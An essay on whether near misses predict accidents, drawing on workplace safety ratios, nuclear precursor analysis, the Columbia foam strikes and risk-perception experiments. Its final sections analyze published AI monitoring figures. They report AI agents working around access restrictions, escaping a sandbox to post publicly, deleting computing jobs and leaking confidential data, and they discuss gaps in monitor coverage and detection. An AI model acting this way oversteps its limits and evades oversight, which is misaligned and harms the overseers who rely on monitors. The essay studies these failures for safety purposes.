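Someone may have calculated the accident counts behind the 1:29:300 ratio from the ratio itself. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* lists 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 were major or fatal, 48,334 caused minor injuries, and 500,000 caused no injuries. Those are almost exactly the numbers you get by dividing 550,000 in the proportions 1:29:300, and real accident records seldom fit a ratio so closely. One critic quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* thinks Heinrich was "probably accurately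 reporting bad data."

The foundry paper also shows how people misuse the ratio. It concerns explosions in Chinese foundries that cast metal in sand molds, and official records contained only one since 2001. The paper assumes that 329 lesser accidents also occurred and arrives at a frequency of 1.25 per 1,000 foundries a year. That is the rate for all 330 accidents in 24,000 foundries over 11 years, although only one of them was recorded.

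Later data sets gave different ratios. *Quality indicators for ICU* recounts that Frank Bird analyzed 1,753,498 accidents more than 30 years after Heinrich and found about 10 minor injuries for each serious one, compared with Heinrich's 29. Company records generally have the triangle's shape, with fewer injuries at each higher level of severity, but the proportions vary from company to company.

Nearly every activity produces more small mishaps than deaths, so this pattern alone doesn't make near misses useful. A safety manager needs to know whether a workplace with more small mishaps this year will have more deaths next year, and whether preventing the mishaps would prevent the deaths.

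Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) used a federal database to study whether near misses and less severe injuries in mines affect the number of deaths over time, as they explain in *The safety triangle*, an interview in ISHN. They found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a subsequent year, though with significant caveats.

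That is evidence for the triangle, but it doesn't show whether preventing small mishaps would prevent deaths. A badly run mine might have more cut hands and more roof collapses, so cuts would predict collapses even if bad management were their only shared cause. If the mine then handed out better gloves, cuts would fall but the roof would be no safer. The gloves would also make cuts a worse predictor of collapses, because the mine would now look well run.

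Something like this seems to have happened at General Motors. Taubitz, its global safety director in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the exposures that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains, strains or other reportable injuries. When Taubitz and colleagues took this to senior management, the triangle was "a huge barrier," because managers believed that reducing minor injuries would prevent the more serious ones too.

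Heinrich's defenders reply that his ratio was meant only for similar accidents. A worker who slips on the same oily floor 330 times may well be unhurt most times and badly hurt once, but those slips shouldn't be expected to predict refinery explosions. Some researchers have therefore built separate pyramids from records of chemical accidents, as *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* notes.

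I think the reply is right in principle, but it gives up most of what made the triangle attractive.

 A manager needs a separate ratio for each type of accident, and the most serious types have too few cases to supply one.

A made-up example shows how much the mix of accident types matters. Suppose one fall from height in 50 is fatal, but only one hand cut in 100,000. A company with 100 falls and 10,000 cuts a year should expect 2.1 deaths a year. If it prevents 90% of the cuts, total accidents drop by 89%, from 10,100 to 1,100, but expected deaths drop only to 2.01.

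### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scores each event separately instead of using the fixed ratio. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, uses the precursor analysis described earlier to give each event a probability of damage to the reactor core.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of event. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken but wasn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

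Analysts often have to reconstruct how long equipment was unavailable. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers work out that it would not have started at any time since its last successful test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance on five days during that period, the plant had neither generator on those days. Analysts score this overlap as well as the single fault, even though nobody knew about it at the time.

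The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The threshold can be higher for disturbances, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

The analysis starts with reports that plants must file by law. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, attributes "virtually absolute" compliance to severe penalties and the NRC's permanent inspectors at every plant. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports for 2024. Screeners dropped 141, and analysis of the other 24 yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the plant had filed no event report.

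### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002, inspectors working for the plant's owner found cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the lid's structural steel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining held back the coolant. The lining was about 9.5 millimeters thick and, according to the NRC, was never meant to provide structural strength.

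NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives the event a score of 0.006, or about one in 170. The steps of the calculation show where such a number comes from:

1. Analysts looked at the year before the discovery and estimated, partly from expert judgment, how likely the weakened lid was to fail. They put the chance of a large leak at 3%, compared with a normal five in a million.
2. After a large leak, pumps have to recirculate water that collects in a sump. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged this one, and the analysts gave that a 20% chance.
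3. They gave an 80% chance that the system would not recover from a clogged sump.

These three figures multiply to 0.0048, which is most of the score. Smaller leaks account for much of the rest, partly because a design fault would have disabled the high-pressure pumps.

The combination of faults matters a great deal. With normal lid strength, the sump and pump faults each scored below one in 10,000. But all three faults existed together for at least a year, so a leak would have happened while the plant's backup cooling was already impaired. The score is also quite uncertain, ranging from around half a percent to several percent when analysts varied their assumptions about the sump.

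The warning from Davis-Besse came very late. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and a count of precursors can't include a leak that nobody has found. In 1993 the industry considered this kind of damage and judged it unlikely, because it expected people to notice leaks before the lid corroded badly. The NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

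The warning signs included deposits on the plant's air coolers, which staff had to clean nine times in 1999 after several years in which they had not needed cleaning. The deposits were reddish brown, which the owner attributed to corrosion in the coolers themselves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner later acknowledged that staff had recognized the individual problems but not their "collective significance." *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department document, contrasts this with the two space shuttle disasters, where earlier damage to the same parts looks in hindsight like an obvious warning.

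### Whether precursors foretold accidents

The best evidence for the program's approach comes from an event at the same plant 25 years earlier. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that time the core was badly damaged. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) write that all major nuclear accidents had such forerunners.

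Picking out the right forerunner in advance is much harder. The program began after Three Mile Island, so nobody had scored the 1977 stuck valve before the accident. Ranking events by score would not have helped much anyway. The NRC list has 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, and the stuck valve, at one in 1,000, ties for the lowest score among them. An instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in 1978 scored 300 times as high.

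Counting precursors by type might have worked better than scoring them, because valves that failed to close properly appear in at least three other significant precursors before the accident. Sattison argues that a good program should rank precursors by how often each type occurs as well as by score, and regrets that the urgency after Three Mile Island pushed this program toward scores alone.

Analysts can also estimate the rate of core damage by adding up the scores and dividing by years of reactor operation. For 1969–1979 the estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or about one accident in 430 reactor-years. It includes the severe core damage at Three Mile Island, so it is partly a record of that accident and doesn't count as a prediction of it.

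An industry group replied that the figure was too high by a factor of 30, according to an NRC (1983) letter. Part of the difference arose because the group counted reactor operating time into 1982 but left out the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which necessarily lowers the rate. The group also gave credit for repairs made after earlier accidents, which is more defensible if the aim is to predict the future.

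Accidents are too rare to settle such arguments. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. Their precursor-based estimate for American reactors fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island and is now below one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, roughly 100 reactors would have less than one accident a century, so several decades without an accident cannot confirm the estimate.

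They also report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors of non-negligible significance from 2000 to 2010. These models cover a technology that engineers have studied in detail for half a century. The figure includes only events that people noticed, and there may be others that the models also did not capture.

#### Why the number of precursors is a poor measure of risk

The program's count of precursors fell from 63 in 1987 to 32 in 1988, according to Sattison, but the 1988 count includes only events that scored above one in a million. The 1987 count was 33 under that definition. The program has changed its screening rules and models so often that Sattison considers its reports unsuitable for judging overall trends in risk.

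Even with a constant definition, the number of precursors can be a poor measure of total risk. Hunter reports 74 precursors for 2015–2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. Two of them, less than 3% of the count, account for about 65% of the total risk. Meanwhile, the number of precursors involving emergency generators has risen, with 16 in the past three years, which ties the program's record.

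### Hospitals and roads

People often cite hospital figures as evidence that near misses are plentiful. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. Heinrich's ratio would give 91%, 9% and 0.3%. Wei and Heim suggest that AI near misses may be similarly valuable if they occur in similar proportions.

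These percentages cover only reported incidents, though, and staff may be less likely to report an error that hurt nobody. If they reported every harmful incident but only a third of the harmless ones, the true share of harmless incidents would be about 93%. A breakdown by severity at one time also cannot show whether a hospital with more harmless errors later has more deaths. Finding out would require following several hospitals, or one hospital for several years, as the NIOSH researchers did with mines.

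Traffic engineers use a more direct kind of near miss. A single junction may have too few crashes to compare one year with the next, so they count conflicts, such as a driver braking hard to avoid a cyclist. A conflict has nearly all the same causes as a crash, since a slightly slower reaction would have turned the conflict into a crash. The type of conflict still matters, because cars braking sharply in a queue are weak evidence about the danger from trucks turning across a cycle lane.

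Counts of disengagements in self-driving cars have been much less useful. California has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report each time the software gives up control or a human driver takes over. Many disengagements are not near misses, because the car would have been fine if the driver had waited. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a less cautious competitor. Its rate will probably also rise if it moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a busy downtown, even if the software is improving. Once a car has no driver inside, there are no driver takeovers to count.

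Disengagements per mile are therefore a poor way to rank companies by safety. A company can use them to check whether its own software needs less help than before, if the routes and the instructions to drivers stay the same.

### Which conditions AI deployments meet

Near misses predict harm best when they share a causal path with it, when exposure is stable, and when people or machines record them the same way over time. AI deployments partly meet each condition.

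Some AI near misses follow almost the entire path to an accident. A blocked upload of customer data is as close to a leak as Davis-Besse was to a loss of coolant, while a routine refusal is more like a hand cut. Developers can separately count the kinds of near miss they know about, but their list of possible accidents is probably no more complete than the nuclear engineers' list.

A developer can measure exposure by counting how many times its agent ran last month, while a factory can only guess how many times someone nearly slipped. But people give a more capable model harder tasks and more permissions, so a thousand runs in June may carry quite different risks from a thousand runs in January.

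A monitor can record near misses very consistently as long as it stays the same, because software doesn't get tired or worry about blame, as a nurse might. A new monitor makes earlier and later counts hard to compare, as the NRC's new threshold did in 1988. A developer that has kept its records can fix this by running the new monitor over old activity. The NRC did something similar with its precursors from 1982 and 1983, which it finished analyzing only in 1997 and selected by the same criteria as those from the mid-1990s.

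Replacing the model is more serious, because the new one may fail in different ways. Nuclear plants change slowly, so a valve failure in 1977 was still relevant in 1979, and a Davis-Besse analysis was still worth finishing almost three years after the event. The mine study used one year's incidents to predict deaths in a later year. If developers replace a model every few months, it may be out of use before anyone can compare its near misses with later accidents.

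A developer could make a quicker comparison across the many companies that use the same model at the same time, by checking whether those with the most blocked uploads in one month have the most confirmed leaks in the next. The developer would need to adjust for how much each company uses the model and how hard it looks for leaks, since a company that looks harder will find more of both.

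## Experiments on how people judge near misses

A near miss that predicts harm is useful only if somebody treats it as a warning. But in experiments, people often see a lucky escape as a sign that they were safe, and take more risk next time.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school ran most of these experiments. They use "near miss" more narrowly than above, only for events in which chance prevented the harm. Their results therefore apply more directly to the customer upload that failed because the public site was down than to the one that a monitor blocked.

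### The lucky project manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss. People rated the manager who avoided failure by luck about the same as the successful one, and rated the failed manager significantly lower. The NASA staff showed the same pattern, although judging missions was part of their work.

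In a second set of experiments, people made the risky choices themselves. Dillon and Tinsley had participants plan the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

If you don't know how dangerous a trip is, surviving it is weak evidence that it is less dangerous than you feared. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this doesn't fully explain the results, because people felt less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone might still put the chance of wheel damage at 30% and yet feel comfortable driving on. So a company that wants to detect this bias in its staff should look at their decisions as well as the probabilities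 they write down.

### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

If a hurricane turns away at the last minute, a homeowner can think of it as a disaster that didn't happen or as one that almost did. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that thinking of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen led people to underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and led to more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise.

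People seem to interpret a near miss differently depending on whether it left visible damage. In the first experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who heard about an earlier hurricane near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, but it didn't change their appetite for risk.

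This suggests an easy change to the logs of AI monitors, which is to record the harm that a blocked action would have caused. The entry "4,000 customers' addresses would have been public within a second" presents the event as a disaster that almost happened, while "upload blocked" presents it as one that didn't happen.

In three studies, organizational messages that promoted accountability, the importance of the project or caution about risk also led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. But drawing attention to how close the harm came may not be enough to make people more critical. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* describes two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which a wheel of fortune sometimes stopped close to a large penalty. Those narrow escapes made people feel luckier.

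### Replications and contrary results

Several papers have reported the hurricane result, but they come from the same small group of researchers. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) had already reported it. According to Newswise, members of the public and risk experts in that work bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

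A closely related effect is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The original 1988 experiment had only 20 participants. In a preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found an effect in the same direction. This makes the ratings of the lucky manager more believable, but provides little evidence about whether near misses lead people to take more risk themselves.

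The most substantial contrary evidence comes from *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), which combined seven experiments using a computer game. In the game, 841 students chose where to live over 400 rounds. Disasters never hit houses in the safe village but occasionally hit houses in the two risky ones. When a disaster hit a player's own house, the share of players who moved in the next round rose by 53 percentage points in one risky village and 45 in the other. When it hit only the neighbors, the share rose by 14 and 8 points. If anything, these near misses made players slightly more cautious.

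The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because players saw their neighbors' houses turn black on the map, and visible damage made people more cautious in the hurricane experiments. The game also displayed the exact odds throughout, so a near miss gave players no new information about the danger. A move counted even if the player went to another house in the same village, where the risk was identical.

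Surveys and field studies also give mixed results. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* found that Irish agricultural students who had a close call in the past year tended to rate farm work as more dangerous. But students who do the most dangerous jobs will have more close calls and good reason to rate the danger highly. A study of evacuations in South Carolina, described by PreventionWeb, found that leaving unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran.

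The evidence as a whole supports the fairly narrow claim that people are most likely to become complacent after a near miss that leaves no sign of damage. Unfortunately, most AI near misses leave no such sign.

### The Columbia foam strikes

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the shuttle's wing. Foam had been coming off these tanks for over 20 years.

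The shuttle's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the flight. Yet NASA replaced more than 300 damaged heat-resistant tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), NASA's engineers and managers increasingly accepted foam loss with each successful landing and came to treat it as a maintenance problem. They labeled it "in-family", meaning that they had seen it before and believed they understood it. In the chapter *History As Cause*, the Board describes this as the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of something that the rules forbid.

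In October 2002, two flights before the Columbia accident, a large piece of foam broke off one of the ramps where the tank attaches to the shuttle and left a hole about three inches deep in the insulation on a booster rocket. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from this area as an anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked only for a study of the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

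A slide for the next flight argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage "in 112 flights", three of them with known foam loss from a ramp. Only those three flights tested whether the shuttle could survive losing such a large piece, and three harmless losses are very weak evidence that it could. If each loss had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle, all three would still be harmless about 5% of the time.

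NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The calculation left out three earlier losses and counted flights without usable photographs as flights with no foam loss. After the accident, the Board had NASA review all the available images, which revealed two more losses and brought the total to seven in 72 flights with adequate images, or about 10%.

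Gaps in camera coverage also produced a misleading pattern. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia, but the Board noticed that cameras had captured the area on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30.

NASA had received a much clearer warning in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and the commander later said the heat might have burned through without it. Mission Control had told the crew to inspect the damage during that flight, but in 2003 managers declined to have Columbia's crew do the same.

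The Columbia case shows something a short experiment cannot, which is how a feeling of safety can become official over many years as people write it into labels, slides and deadlines that later managers rely on. But it cannot isolate the cause, because NASA was also under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time. That pressure would have encouraged managers to keep flying even if they had judged the foam correctly. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership, alongside more basic psychological factors, is sometimes to blame when organizations fail to learn from near misses. The choice of case is also a limitation, since investigators study Columbia because it ended in disaster, and few people investigate programs that ignored similar warnings and never had an accident.

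### When a safeguard prevents the harm

Hospital staff, at least, judge an error caught by a routine check very differently from one avoided by luck. For *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues (2019) surveyed 95 members of a department that treats cancer with radiation. Patients with pacemakers need clearance from a heart specialist before such treatment. Each person rated six versions of a case involving such a patient from 1 (failure) to 7 (success), and rated how likely colleagues would be to report each version, also from 1 to 7.

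| What happens | Success | Likelihood of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check, and the patient has no pacemaker | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| A systematic check finds the pacemaker | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Someone finds the pacemaker incidentally | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| By chance, the patient has no pacemaker | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| The patient has a pacemaker but suffers no harm | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| The patient has a pacemaker and develops an irregular heartbeat | 1.2 | 6.5 |

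Hospital staff rated the systematic catch as highly as a case with no problem at all, and expected few colleagues to report it. They rated the lucky escapes as near failures, unlike the people who judged the project manager in 2008. This may be partly because the staff saw all six versions, which makes the role of luck obvious, and were judging a familiar safety rule in their own department.

A systematic catch is evidence that the safeguard works, so feeling reassured by it is partly reasonable. But it is also evidence that there was a problem to catch, which can outweigh the reassurance.

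Suppose a developer has a new agent that is equally likely to be careful, attempting one dangerous upload per 1,000 runs, or careless, attempting ten. Its monitor is equally likely to be good, catching 90% of attempts, or weak, catching 50%. Before the first run, the developer should expect about 1.7 missed uploads per 1,000 runs (an average of 5.5 attempts, of which the monitor misses an average of 30%). On the first run, the monitor blocks an upload. The chance that the monitor is good rises from 50% to 64%, but the chance that the agent is careless rises from 50% to 91%. Overall, the successful catch should raise the developer's estimate to about 2.2 missed uploads per 1,000 runs.

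If the monitor had missed that upload and the public site had been down, the expected number of misses would have risen to about 4.0. If the developer had already known exactly how often the agent attempts such uploads, the catch would have lowered the expected number by about a fifth. The right reaction to a catch therefore depends on whether the developer is less sure about the agent or about the monitor.

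### From short stories to thousands of alerts

Participants in most of these experiments read a short description and made a decision. A reviewer at an AI company, by contrast, may see thousands of alerts, many of them false positives, and rarely learn what would have happened without the safeguard.

Repeated experience could make the bias worse. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned about risks this way acted as if rare events were less likely than they were. In their own game, even direct harm had only a brief effect. After the first disaster that hit their house, 70% of players moved in the next round, but only 25% moved in the round after that. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alert may never suffer a visible loss.

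But a safety team has written procedures, colleagues who can disagree, and statistics on past alerts, which might reduce the bias. Reviewers at Anthropic have dismissed correct flags, and warnings were missed before an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Fatigue or a high rate of false positives could have caused these errors, so they don't show that earlier near misses had made anyone complacent.

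An experiment with working safety reviewers could separate these explanations. Researchers would give each reviewer a queue of perhaps 2,000 alerts, with the same proportion of false positives as in real work, and randomly assign reviewers to four groups. Three groups would see an agent try to upload a customer file to a public site. In the first, the monitor would block the upload; in the second, the site would be down; and in the third, the file would leak. The fourth group would see no attempt. Each reviewer would then decide whether to give the agent access to a second customer database, and estimate how often the agent attempts such uploads and how many the monitor misses. Other reviewers would read the same event as a short story, to show whether the long queue changes the result.

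If 50% of one group and 35% of another approved the access, researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several developers would probably have to take part. If reviewers approved the access more often after the lucky escape than after no attempt at all, the bias would have carried over to their work. If approvals rose only after the block, researchers could use the estimates to check whether the reviewers had trusted the monitor more than one catch justifies.

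## Monitoring figures published by AI developers

Outsiders cannot see the alert queues inside AI companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures from them. The most detailed figures are about AI agents that the companies' own staff use to write code and run experiments. For public products, the figures mostly show how often a filter triggered, whether or not there was a real problem.

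### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that checks its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and sees the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. It therefore cannot stop an action in the session it reviews, although staff can limit the damage afterward.

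In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently and secretly pursues goals of its own. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams.

If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 runs. The rate of real problems must be lower, because many alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. If tests produced 600 of the 1,000 alerts, 400 remain, and if they produced 900, only 100 do. Some of the remaining alerts may also be false positives.

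Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. Out of 50 million runs, as many as 50,000 could have gone unmonitored. If those runs were typical, they would contain about one moderate case. But an engineer who builds a custom setup may also give the agent unusual permissions, and if such cases were 100 times as common in the unmonitored runs, there would be about 100 of them. A coverage figure is also based only on the activity a company knew about at the time, so later discoveries can lower it.

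The absence of any top-severity case is good evidence that blatant scheming was very rare, but much weaker evidence about careful scheming. By the rule of three, 30 million independent runs without a case would put the rate below about one in 10 million, if the monitor missed nothing. But the monitor and the agents run on models from the same company, and such models tend to make similar mistakes. A scheming agent would also have a reason to hide its scheming.

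OpenAI could learn from individual catches without knowing the detection probability. In one case, an agent received an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this, and reworded them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

### A monitor that flagged every reported case

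OpenAI also stated that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. How strongly this supports a detection probability near 100% depends on how many reports there were and what they were about.

Suppose there were 20 reports. A monitor that catches 86% of such cases would flag all 20 about 5% of the time, so 86% is the lower 95% confidence limit on its detection probability. With 200 reports, the limit rises to 98.5%. If 400 of the moderate alerts were real problems, then given 20 reports the monitor could have missed up to about 65 others, and given 200 reports up to about 6.

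Both calculations treat the reports as a random sample of all problems, which they almost certainly were not. Employees report what they notice, such as a missing file or a strange message. If there were 1,000 problems, half obvious and half subtle, a monitor that caught all the obvious ones and a fifth of the subtle ones would miss 400. But if employees reported only obvious problems, the monitor would have flagged every reported case, whether there were 20 reports or 200. Capture–recapture would also estimate zero misses, because every reported problem had been flagged.

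Even a few subtle cases among the reports would make the test much harder to pass. If one of 20 reports concerned a subtle problem, this monitor would have a 20% chance of flagging all 20. With 200 reports, ten of them subtle, its chance of flagging them all would be about one in 10 million. Outsiders would therefore learn a lot from the number of reports and a rough description of how employees noticed each problem.

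OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in real traffic. In a separate evaluation, the monitor performed perfectly when agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

The statement is better evidence about the employees. If they reported 20 cases while the monitor found 400 real ones, they reported only 5% as many. A company that relied on its staff to notice such problems would miss most of them.

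### A model that kept trying

The March figures describe the agents OpenAI was using at the time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had not caught.

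In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model got out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public GitHub page, in line with the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The disclosure happened, so this was not a near miss, even if the damage was small.

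OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI gave no counts but reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

A replay is more realistic than an invented test, but it can only cover failures that somebody has already found. OpenAI also warned that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay. If the monitor raises no alert, staff have to check whether it missed something or whether the model behaved better the second time.

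Nobody should apply the March alert rate to a model like this, because its runs are much longer.

### Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic gives more detail about coverage, and reports problems per *completion*, meaning a single response from the model. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors that review stored records of internal use. One reads only the completion, and the other also reads the conversation that led to it. They sample different kinds of traffic at very different rates:

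| Internal traffic | Completion only | Completion and earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent software | All completions with written reasoning | 25% of those in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of completions with written reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | An additional 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. These rates apply to most internal users, though not all.

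Sampling a quarter of actions covers more than a quarter of the activity, because an agent usually takes many actions and each sample includes what came before. If a run has ten actions and the samples are independent, there is a 94% chance that the second monitor reads at least one of them. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is 2%. Even at the higher rate, the last action in a run is less likely to be read than earlier ones, because no later sample can include it. Unless the first monitor flags it, the second has only a 25% chance of reading it.

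The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists the same sampling rates for August. It also mentions that an agent not covered by the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered the deletion only because the jobs were gone.

In its system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave rates for several kinds of behavior, mostly in earlier versions of the model. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of completions, as did cases where the model started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. Clear dishonesty and unauthorized data transfers each appeared in less than 0.0002%.

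The data transfers resemble the invented example of the customer upload. The model occasionally shared confidential information with Anthropic employees through services that create web pages outsiders could open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent, and afterward added classifiers and network controls to prevent such transfers. They count as lucky near misses or harm events depending on whether an outsider ever opened the pages.

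A rate per completion can make a problem look rarer than it is. If a typical run has 100 completions and an attempt to get around a restriction takes up only one of them, then 0.01% of completions corresponds to 1% of runs. Anthropic did not publish the number of completions alongside these rates, so the number of attempts is unclear. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 attempts in 10 million completions and almost 100,000 in a billion. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic mentions a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model.

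Later system cards repeat the 0.01% limit. Anthropic used it for attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to bypass network restrictions, again for Claude Opus 5, and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Identical limits don't show that the models behaved equally well. One model could have a rate of 0.009% and another 0.0001%, a 90-fold difference, and both would be below the limit.

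The monitored activity changed too. The April system left out most evaluations, but the figures for Opus 4.8 include evaluation transcripts. Anthropic also cautioned that the worst behavior it saw from Opus 4.8 may have been milder than Mythos Preview's partly because staff had used Opus 4.8 less before its release.

Anthropic's monitoring of these models found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in any of them. For at least three, it also found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. These findings are less reassuring if models get better at hiding such behavior. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert tasks without detection, and calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor."

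### From a flag to a human reviewer

People at Anthropic read only about 50 of the flagged runs each week. In the April update, the monitor that reads the earlier conversation flagged about 1% of internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and a summarizing tool then chose about 30 cases a week for a researcher.

Suppose the monitor reads a million exchanges in a week. It flags 10,000, the second stage keeps 500, and a researcher sees summaries of about 30. If the number of problems doubled, the researcher might still see about 30. The number of cases people review therefore reflects how much time the reviewers have, and may not rise when the agents behave worse.

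Anthropic tested the second stage by mixing five transcripts from a staged exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With so few cases, the true detection probability could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring how the changes affect detection.

The stages can also disagree about real incidents. Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs on two occasions. The first stage flagged both, but the second did not pass them on to researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed that stage to emphasize more dangerous behavior. Whether the monitor caught these deletions therefore depends on which stage is counted.

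Results for the first stage also vary with the test. The monitor that reads only completions flagged at least 96% of the test conversations in two versions of one benchmark, but 72% of a set of artificial single completions. Part of the reason is that it sometimes lets a completion pass when the model considers a harmful action and then rejects it. (Whether that should count as a miss is debatable.)

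When Anthropic upgraded the other monitor so that it reasons before it decides, detection rose from 92% to 100% on artificial transcripts of dangerous behavior. The upgraded monitor caught five of seven internal transcripts that staff had chosen because they showed reckless behavior or a security risk, down from six before the upgrade. A difference of one transcript could easily be chance, but a developer who tested only the artificial transcripts would not have seen it.

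Anthropic's best guess is that detection is high for most risks posed by a coding agent, but it says a model that knew about certain weaknesses could make detection very low.

### Flaws in training environments

Developers also monitor models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on automated tasks, called environments, and receives a reward when it appears to succeed. A badly built environment may reward cheating, and the model may learn to cheat elsewhere.

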